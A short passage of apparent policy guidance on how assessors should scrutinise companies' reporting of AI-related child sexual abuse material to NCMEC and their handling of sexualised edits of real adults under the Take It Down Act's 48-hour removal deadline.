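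A "Generative AI" label doesn't describe the source of reported material in enough detail. A company should give separate figures for training data, uploads, written requests and generated images, and count a resubmitted report only once. It should also state what share of the reports in each group included the file and a location or web address. A company that withdraws many reports may be checking its work more honestly than one that withdraws none, so the assessor should compare withdrawals with the number of reports that people reviewed.

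None of these reports cover sexual images of adults, because the duty to report to NCMEC concerns only children. An assessor has to ask separately how many sexualised edits of real adults a service blocked, how many removal requests it received, and how many it met within the Take It Down Act's 48-hour deadline.
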